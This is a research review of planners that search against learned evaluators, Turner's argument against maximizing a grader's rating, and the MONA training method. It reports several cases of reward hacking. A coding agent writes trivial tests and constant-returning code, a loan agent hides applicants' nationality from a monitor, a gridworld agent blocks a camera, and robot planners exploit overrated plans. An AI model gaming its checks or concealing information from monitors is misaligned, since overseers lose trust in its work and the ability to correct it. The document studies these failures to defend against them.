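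Part of the explanation is probably that the held-out pairs are easier to order. The recorded segments range from clean runs to runs with heavy random noise, while the proposals are 256 variations of one plan, so ranking them requires much finer distinctions. Suppose the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on both. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2.6 among the segments, the evaluator orders 88% of pairs correctly. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.07 among the proposals, its correlation with the evaluator's scores is 0.07.

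The proposals can also lead to states that the labelled data never covered. In one recorded run with synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into an unvisited part of the workspace and stayed there because the evaluator rated that region highly. Accuracy on labelled data therefore doesn't establish whether an evaluator will rank proposals usefully. The hopper evaluator's scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward per step in the labelled data, but 0.66 with the true returns of the proposals. The covariance formula uses the second correlation to predict how the true return changes when search begins. In 11 of 13 settings, the prediction was within 6% of what Bakshi and Bose measured.

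Bakshi and Bose traced the worst result, which came from very accurate human labels, to the 55 of 300 pairs that the person had marked as too close to call. When they put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they dropped the 55 close pairs instead, the drawer stayed shut in every run, even though the remaining pairs were in their true order. Planning depends most on these close comparisons because a planner's proposals all resemble one another. In a recorded run, the arm made the pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle.

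### How much of an estimated gain to trust

Suppose that the $N$ proposals in some state have scores $\hat J_i$, true returns $J_i$ and errors $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. The planner gives them weights $w_i$, scaled so that they average 1. The distance it moves from equal weights is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

This is 0 without search and $\sqrt{N/k-1}$ when $k$ plans share all the weight equally, so it is about 16 for the single best of 256 plans. The estimated and true gains over equal weights are

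$$\hat\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\hat J_i, \qquad \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)J_i$$

The lemma of Bakshi and Bose limits the gap between them. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, then

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

To prove it, subtract one gain from the other, which leaves the average of $(w_i-1)e_i$. Because the terms $w_i-1$ average zero, replacing $e_i$ by $e_i-\bar e$, its difference from the mean error, changes nothing:

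$$\hat\Delta-\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an average of products by the product of the two root mean squares, here $s$ and $\sigma_e$. The average reaches this bound when the evaluator overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so no smaller bound holds for all errors with this spread.

If all that is known about the errors is that their spread is at most $\sigma$, the planner is therefore guaranteed a true gain of at least $\hat\Delta - \sigma s$. The same inequality, applied to the scores, shows that $\hat\Delta$ is at most $\sigma_{\hat J}\,s$, where $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is the spread of the scores. So if the errors may be as widely spread as the scores, the guaranteed gain can't be positive, and the planner does best not to search.

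If the errors have a smaller spread, the weights with the best guarantee are

$$w_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat J_i-c}{\lambda}\right\}$$

where $c$ makes them average 1. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic alternative to best-of-N has the same form. As the temperature falls, the planner moves further from equal weights. Each small increase in $s$ adds $\lambda s$ times as much to the estimated gain and $\sigma$ times as much to the possible error. The product $\lambda s$ starts at $\sigma_{\hat J}$ and shrinks as the search gets harder, so the planner should stop when

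$$\lambda s = \sigma$$

For example, four plans with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 10 have an average of 4 and a spread of 3.74. If the error spread can be as large as 3.5, putting all the weight on the best plan has an estimated gain of 6 but a guaranteed gain of only $6 - 3.5\sqrt3 = -0.06$. The rule instead gives the plans 0%, 8%, 23% and 69% of the weight, which guarantees a gain of 0.24. If the limit on the error spread were 1, the rule would put all the weight on the best plan, and if it were 4, the rule would weight the plans equally.

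Bakshi and Bose tested the rule in 2,042 states where they knew the true error spread. It never lost, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations of the true return across settings. Hard search with the usual MPPI weights gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that chooses a new action at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

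The guarantee covers only the choice among the proposals in one state. Random noise in the proposals also lowers the planner's return, which is why weighting them equally did worse than the cloned policy. The planner can also lose return through effects that occur after its 20 steps. On the plate, choosing among proposals increased true return over an episode, and the loss came from these later effects.

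### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

In practice nobody knows the error spread. One common substitute is the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of evaluators trained separately. In these experiments it was too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because evaluators that learn from the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead have an oracle, which knows the true returns, or a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the evaluator agrees on a share $c$ of them, the estimated correlation and error spread are

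$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big), \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$$

With 65 agreements, for instance, $\hat\rho$ is 0.45 and the assumed error spread is 89% of the scores' spread, so the planner can search only a little. With 50 or fewer, it doesn't search.

When the oracle did the ranking, the calibrated planner succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer with synthetic labels and in all 50 on the plate, with returns of 840 and 959. With human labels on the drawer, it correctly did not search and scored 852. These results made it the safest of the methods tested. Its rule prevents severe failures but can't supply information that the evaluator lacks, and all three returns are below what the cloned policy achieved without planning. Among the tasks in the table, the planner beat the cloned policy only on the hopper, where it scored 539.

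The results of human calibration depended on who did it. With one person's comparisons, the planner trusted the evaluator trained on that person's own labels and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's comparisons, the planner succeeded in all 10. A person who shares the evaluator's bias can't detect it when calibrating. Both people also called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made agreement on the remaining, clearer pairs look too good. Correcting for the ties raised the first person's result to 10 of 10.

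Labeling episodes that the planner itself produced helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer evaluator on 250 synthetic labels, ran the planner against it, and added 250 labels from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original recordings. Subtracting the disagreement among five such evaluators from their average score raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. The penalty also did well with the original synthetic labels, scoring 801, but it failed with human labels, opening the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. The penalty works only when the evaluators disagree about the plans they overrate.

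Picking one action from a few candidates could also hurt performance. In a best-of-N test, the candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action, so the baseline is one noisy copy chosen at random, which scored 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With an evaluator trained on 500 synthetic pairs, the evaluator's top choice of 16 scored 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the random copy for every $N$.

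All these results come from simulations with small evaluators, and most come from 10 or 20 runs. The two human labellers were Bakshi and Bose themselves. The calibration that worked reliably used true returns, which a real robot doesn't have.

### Planning with learned world models

Many planners for robots with cameras score plans with a latent world model instead of a learned reward. The model turns an image into a list of numbers and predicts how a series of actions will change them. A plan's score is the distance between the predicted numbers and those for an image of the goal, so lower is better. The score can be wrong because the predictions are wrong or because the distance is a poor measure of how close the robot is to success.

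Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied a planner that improves its action sequences by gradient descent on this distance. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze. At 720 points in the robot's episodes, they executed the plans produced after different numbers of updates. The robot's average distance from the goal after executing the plan, measured in the model's numbers, was 25.3 with no updates, 23.0 after 10 updates and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, from 16.7 with no updates to 6.7 after 90, so most of the predicted improvement was error.

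In a second test, they gave the same model eight candidates from each of three sources and checked how well it ranked them.

| Source of the candidates | Correlation of predicted and actual rank | Model picks the best of eight | Actual distance of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a model trained on recordings, given the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

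A random pick would be the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model couldn't rank the plans that search had found by optimizing its scores. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but the ones it picked performed worst because few recordings headed for the goal.

The planner that Liu and colleagues built on these findings generates proposals with the trained model, improves each with a few updates and picks the one with the lowest predicted distance. A penalty keeps the updates close to the original proposal. With five updates, the planner reached the goal in 89.1% of episodes, compared with 67.6% for gradient search, and used 1/26 of the computation. Its success rate was 78.7% without updates, and 44.7% when it executed a single proposal without selection. In a test on one model, two updates gave the highest success rate, 94.7%, and twenty gave 90.7%. Much of the advantage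 over gradient search comes from the trained proposals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from searching harder.

A wider search did help in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which tested two published models. The models' planners use the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring few, draws new sequences around those, and after several rounds executes the average of the best from the last round. Zhang and Li also executed every candidate from the final round. The table gives success rates in per cent for one of the models, JEPA-WM. The small search scored 320 sequences per plan, and the large one scored 9,000.

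| Task and search | Replanning | One plan | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate | Random final candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T, small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T, large | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall, small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
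| Wall, large | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

In PointMaze, a ball has to roll to a goal in a maze. With a small search, 90% of the final sets contained a plan that worked, but the top-scored plan worked only 56% of the time. Replanning from new observations made up for most of these bad choices. With a large search, the top-scored plan did no better than a random one from the final round, because thirty rounds of selection had left only plans that the score could barely distinguish. A success rate of about 90% with replanning therefore doesn't show how well the score ranks plans.

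The source of the errors differed between tasks. When Zhang and Li replaced the predicted outcome with an image of the actual one, the ranking of the final PointMaze candidates became almost perfect, so the errors came from the predictions. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the same change made little difference, which suggests that the distance measure was the source. Zhang and Li also trained two new evaluators that ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the original distance did, but neither raised the planners' success rate.

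With learned distances, extra gradient updates soon stopped helping on AntMaze, and a wider search raised success in Zhang and Li's tests. Harder search against learned rewards, however, often did serious damage. One likely reason is that a distance can't fall below zero, so once a plan seems to reach the goal, errors can't make another plan look much better. A learned reward has no such limit. The planner with learned rewards also started from a good cloned policy, so its performance had further to fall.

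### Turner's argument against searching for the highest grade

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, in one essay with Garrett Baker and another on his own, that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to find the plan that its evaluator rates highest. His running example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. The argument has five premises:

1. Such an agent pursues the rating. Diamonds matter to it only as far as they affect the rating.
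2. Every realistic evaluator overrates some plans, even for goals as simple as planting flowers.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a rich enough set contains plans that the evaluator overrates enormously.
4. A powerful search finds them, since a large enough error outscores any honest plan.
5. A cleverer evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent can work out how the evaluator judges and design plans to fool it. Turner was about 90% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand this, even one reasonably smarter than the agent.

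Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. As they get cleverer, the second child learns to exploit his mother's mistakes, while the first has no reason to look for them. The argument doesn't apply to ratings that people use only as feedback in training, or to someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds best.

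The robot experiments support the premise that evaluators overrate some plans, and they show that even a simple search can find them. The planner had no model of the evaluator and tried only 256 noisy variations of a sensible plan, yet it lost most of the return on the drawer task. But search improved results on the window task, and 2,000 labels were enough for it to beat the cloned policy on the drawer task, so the experiments don't support the claim that searching harder against an imperfect evaluator must fail. Overrated plans do harm only if they make up most of the highest-scoring plans the planner searches. Turner's conclusion concerns a superintelligent search over an enormous set of plans, and none of these planners comes close to that. None of them reasoned about how the evaluator works either, so the last premise remains untested.

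Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that the danger is real for agents that search a large space of plans, but asked why the alternative would be safer. Someone has to train the agent to value diamonds, and mistakes in judging it during training could lead it to value something slightly different, such as pictures of diamonds. The agent would then optimize for that just as hard. Shah also pointed out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. The experiment in which half the labels went to the planner's own episodes fits this view, since those labels corrected errors that the planner had been exploiting.

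Charles Foster defended Turner by arguing that an agent that pursues ratings needs both the intended motivation and an evaluator it can't exploit, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right motivation. Shah replied that both requirements come from the same difficulty, judging accurately what the model produces. Foster still found direct values more promising on balance, though not obviously so. The robot experiments don't resolve this disagreement, because the cloned policy imitates behaviour and doesn't value anything. It does show that acting without a search for high scores can be safer, but it can't exceed its demonstrations by much. On the drawer task it scored 898, while search with a perfect evaluator scored 1,090.

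Turner had also suggested that realistic agents avoid the problem because they consider only a few plans. Shah answered that whether a short list is safe depends on how the agent came up with it. Liu and colleagues' test supports Shah. With eight candidates each time, the model's rankings were useless for the results of gradient search but informative for proposals learned from recordings.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that a limited search can be dangerous too, since people fall for cults and crazy ideologies without searching through all possible plans. Dai also argued that an agent that gives up maximization may lose out to competitors that don't. Turner replied that maximizing over everything wastes effort, since the agent has to defend its evaluations against its own search. On the drawer, hard search was indeed worse than useless with a poor evaluator, but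 an agent with a good evaluator would have had an advantage over one that didn't search.

Other commenters proposed technical remedies. One suggested that practical planners choose softly, as MPPI does at higher temperatures, instead of always taking the top plan. Dai answered that a soft choice still picks the top plan almost every time if its score is far enough ahead. That is true for any fixed temperature, which is the reason to tie the temperature to the size of the evaluator's errors, as the stopping rule does. Another commenter proposed looking for plans on which many different evaluators agree, but Turner objected that the agent would still be trying to fool all of them. In the robot experiments, penalizing disagreement worked when the evaluators made different mistakes and failed when they had learned the same mistakes from the same person.

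## Short-sighted training on far-sighted approval

A planner that uses learned scores to search for plans can find ones that nobody had in mind, including bad plans that the evaluator overrates. In the opposite design, an overseer judges how much each action helps in the long run, and the agent learns to choose each action only for that judgement and the action's immediate reward.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such approval-directed agents in 2014. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm in this design than in an agent that pursues a goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, but it has no goal of its own that would give it a reason to hide the problem. However,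 the agent's decisions can only be as good as the overseer's judgement. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are best, even if others are better.

A team at Google DeepMind later turned the idea into a training method for language-model agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximizes

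$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big]$$

while MONA looks for the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The training program splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard algorithm.

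If the approval is the expected $V^*$ of the next state, the second expression is $Q^*$, and the agent acts optimally. If $V_\pi$ replaces $V^*$, where $\pi$ is the overseer's policy, the expression is $Q_\pi$, so by the policy improvement theorem the agent does at least as well as the overseer. In the corridor, an agent that maximizes reward plus the values of an overseer who chooses moves by coin toss walks straight to the goal, while an agent trained to imitate that overseer would also move at random.

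The approval has to influence which action the optimizer chooses, and a bonus for progress can do this when the optimizer looks only one step ahead. People who train agents by hand already seem to give this kind of feedback, which is closer to an advantage than to a reward.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the return but not sufficient on their own. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then collect rewards that the sensor would have prevented. MONA is meant to prevent only the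 multi-step kind.

The argument for why it should do so rests on a theorem about incentives. Training can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from each action to its result, from each state to the next, and from the states to the rewards. Training gives the agent an incentive to use an action to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that quantity, to something in the objective. Ordinary training includes all later rewards in the objective, so every later state and reward lies on such a path. MONA includes only the immediate reward and the approval of the current action. No path leads from a later state back to either of them, so training does not reinforce disabling a sensor for the rewards that this makes possible later.

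The theorem doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. It also describes only the training objective, and a trained model may behave in ways that the objective never rewarded. The theorem assumes that later events don't affect the approval, and whether that holds depends on how the developer produces the approval.

### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with two steps. MONA and ordinary training used the same reward at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

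In the first task, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. A fixed copy of the model grades whether the tests are valid and correct, but is not instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt described it as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

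After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent preferred code that always returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents received less measured reward, but their code did better on tests they had not written.

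The reward weights favored the exploit for an agent trained on the sum of both steps' rewards. The grade for test quality added at most 0.1, while shortening the code by 100 characters added 0.2. MONA never trades one step's reward against the other's.

It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests, since trivial tests can be perfectly correct. When Daniel Filan asked about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, thought the grader probably favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run the experiment with a grader that scored only correctness. Lindner considered the imperfect grader a fair model of a person who can't evaluate tests well but finds ten identical ones strange.

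The result therefore depends on a small difference in approval. If the first step of an exploit scores slightly worse than an honest step, MONA trains the agent not to take that step, even though nobody has recognized the exploit. If the two score equally, MONA favors neither, and the outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies.

### Loan decisions

In the second task, the agent summarizes a synthetic loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A correct decision earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches their cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

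The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in its summaries. To find out why, the team changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent's summaries evidently conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed.

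The monitor did little to cause this. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still concealed the information. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance limited what it tried. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to hide information even when no penalty encourages hiding.

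Part of the exploit was also simpler than the definition of multi-step hacking suggests. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model could use the agent's summaries almost as well as the agent could, so the agent had mainly learned to influence an ordinary reader. Later, the agent's decisions became much better than the frozen copy's, which indicates that the two steps had become coordinated.

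Nothing in the MONA agent's training rewarded it for including useful facts in the summary. Lindner's explanation was that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat everything relevant. The task shows that MONA can remove an incentive, but it provides little evidence on whether approval can teach an agent to prepare well for later steps.

### A camera, a horizon and noisy approval

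Approval has a larger role in the third experiment, where an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can therefore get more reward by pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

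Farquhar and colleagues first used a reward that the trained agent never saw to compute a policy that pushes in only one box. They then used that policy's value function as the approval. This function gives no credit for blocking the camera, because the policy would not go on to push in a second box.

They also varied the horizon. With a horizon of $M$ steps and no discount, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} r^I(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + r^A(s_{t+M-1},a_{t+M-1})\Big]$$

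which is MONA for $M = 1$ and ordinary training when $M$ covers the whole episode. An appendix describes the code as adding the approval to the reward at every step instead. For $M = 1$ the two versions agree, but for longer horizons the second would count the same prospects repeatedly, as summing $Q^*$ does.

With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only when it started in positions where the exploit needed few steps, and eventually wherever it started.

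When the reward is correct, looking further ahead makes an agent less dependent on a flawed value estimate. Here the reward is wrong, so looking further ahead brings the agent closer to the best policy for the wrong reward. The approval protects against the exploit because it contains no information about how to benefit from the exploit.

The team added random noise to the approval to simulate a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, while the horizon at which it began to block the camera hardly changed. The range of safe and useful horizons shrank but did not disappear. Lindner described this range as roughly 5 to 15 steps and was surprised by how little harm the noise did. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it exploited the camera less than with very noisy approval.

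Random noise is a mild kind of error, as Lindner acknowledged, because it rarely favours every step of an exploit at once. An overseer that systematically prefers something that happens to set up an exploit would be more dangerous, just as faults shared by many candidates do more damage in reranking than independent errors.

Another test separated MONA's effect on incentives from its effect on what the agent tries. The team started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. This makes sense in the gridworld, where preparing the exploit uses up moves and earns no extra approval.

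### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to automate approval is to let another model finish the task and see how well it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, using a frozen model to read each summary and make the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model never changed, the agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it still learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. When the team changed the nationalities, the decisions changed.

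The horizon was still one step, but the exploit returned because the approval now included the measured reward from the second step, which MONA was supposed to exclude. A summary that conveyed nationality led to decisions with higher reward, so it earned more approval even if nobody considered it a good summary.

The approval in the gridworld was also the value function of a fixed policy, yet it was safe because that policy, the one-box policy, never completes an exploit whose first half has been carried out. The frozen loan model does, unintentionally, because it responds to whatever the summary conveys. A developer who uses rollouts as approval therefore has to know how the model that finishes the task will react to unusual inputs.

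The same concern applies to process reward models with labels from rollouts. Farquhar and colleagues exclude several such methods of automatic labelling from MONA for this reason. They rank the sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Exploits that it may reward |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Very few, but the agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
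| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Those that look like good plans to the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Those that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't understand |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Those that the overseer may complete without noticing |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Any that work in the simulator |
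| Agent finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | The same ones as ordinary training |

They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases. The order is a reasoned guess, and the loan experiment tests only one point in that order.

The third row shows that better forecasts are not always safer. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high forecast and approve. Filan observed that an overseer is safe if they don't foresee the reward from an exploit, or if they foresee it and understand where it comes from, but not if they foresee it without understanding its source. Lindner agreed, but thought the last case would be rare when a person simply thinks a plan through.

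### A learned overseer

A realistic overseer would have to be at least partly learned, because nobody can rate millions of actions by hand. Heath made a first attempt at this in the gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled steps. One estimated the probability that an episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in reward hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

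| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm the earlier findings but are not a new replication. Only the third row is a new result, and its 0% is weak evidence of safety. The run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiments. The agent's average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 of an agent that wanders for 50 steps and achieves nothing. An agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two.

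Heath says this too, and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour. Other runs, of 768 to 3,072 steps, also showed no strong return of reward hacking, but most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or the exploit.

A second difficulty is that one of this overseer's classifiers has to learn what reward hacking looks like, so someone must be able to label it. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can label reward hacking. An overseer trained only to recognize useful steps would be a more relevant test, but harder to build.

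### Strategies that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA gives up strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on human approval would probably not have learned to play it.

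Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example understated what approval could do. Professionals would not have chosen the move, but when they saw it they took it seriously. Go programs also discovered new openings, some of which were harder to appreciate, but playing forward about ten moves in a game of around 200 often made their point clear. A panel of experts with some lookahead might therefore approve of many moves that none of them would have found. Lindner argued similarly that recognizing a good research proposal is much easier than writing one, so an agent trained on a researcher's approval could become a better researcher than its overseer.

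Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's value function as its approval, to see how much better than the amateur it could become. The policy improvement theorem guarantees only that the program would be no worse, so how much it would improve is an empirical question.

In the coding task, giving up measured reward improved the real result because the measured reward was wrong. Where the outcome is easy to check, as in Go, MONA sacrifices performance without this benefit. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for agents whose mistakes people can no longer reliably notice, and for special cases where even a low rate of concealed failure is unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. Good approval is also expensive to collect, though Lindner noted that it can shorten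 training somewhat by leading the agent to promising first steps sooner.

### Planning under one-step training

One-step training doesn't ensure that the trained model thinks only one step ahead. A model may plan in order to work out which action the overseer will approve of, or because of tendencies that it had before this training. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the horizon makes no inherent difference. Any approval function $M(s,a)$ is the optimal Q-function for some reward, namely

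$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where the last term is zero if $s'$ ends the episode. If $M$ is the $Q^*$ column of the corridor table, the formula gives back the original rewards, such as 8 − 9 = −1 for going forward from cell 1. Ordinary training on $R$ and one-step training on $M$ have the same best actions. Whatever safety MONA provides must therefore come from the way people produce $M$.

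Ngo also doubted that approval could be good enough to train a capable agent without rewarding long-term manipulation. Suppose an agent is writing a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, they may approve of the paragraph and so reward the first step of the plan.

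Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the argument starts with an agent that already plans to manipulate its overseer. An agent without such a plan would have to discover it through steps that each look better to the overseer than honest ones. Filan replied with a story in which this happens. An AI that makes chemicals produces, by chance, one that would make the overseer slightly woozy and generous. The overseer foresees giving a good rating later, takes that as a good sign and approves now, so the next chemical is a little stronger. Lindner didn't object to the logic and said the question was how likely such cases are.

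Rohin Shah, later the senior author on *MONA*, had given Ngo a different answer in 2020. A small error in a reward can make an extreme action optimal, such as seizing resources to collect more reward. A small error in a person's approval is unlikely to do the same, because people who saw the agent trying to seize resources would not approve. Ngo's formula is consistent with this. It implies that a safe approval function has an equally safe reward counterpart, but it doesn't give people a way to write that reward down without the approval.

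The disagreement depends on how people judge actions. If they mostly forecast outcomes and rate those, approval has the same weaknesses as outcome-based reward, as it did in the experiment with the frozen model. If they mostly ask whether a step makes sense for the task, preparations for an exploit tend to look odd and score lower. The published experiments used programs and language models as overseers, so they don't settle which of these people do.

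### How long a step should be

MONA does not rule out exploits that fit into a single step. In the coding task, some agents wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. This happened less often under MONA than under ordinary training, and the penalty for long code kept it in check. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect because a single step offers fewer opportunities and starts from a situation that the overseer still understands. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it holds only if the steps are short enough to evaluate.

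The developer decides what counts as a step. Lindner pointed out that chatbots trained on single replies are already close to MONA, with each reply as a step. For a research agent, a step might be an hour of work, after which the overseer judges the approach, instead of a full day, after which the overseer judges the result. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. To apply this rule, developers need to estimate what the model could do in that time and test how well the overseer can judge work of that length.

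A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and reward hacking more likely, but neither effect is certain. In one example, an agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and another with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. Looking one step ahead, it takes the first path, whose total reward is 182 higher. Looking two steps ahead, it takes the second. An agent can also carry out the first half of an exploit for unrelated reasons, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that a horizon of $M$ steps rules out exploits longer than $M$.

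In versions of the gridworld where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead without exploiting the camera. The safe horizon thus depends on the length of the shortest exploit, which a developer outside a toy environment doesn't know and has to estimate conservatively.
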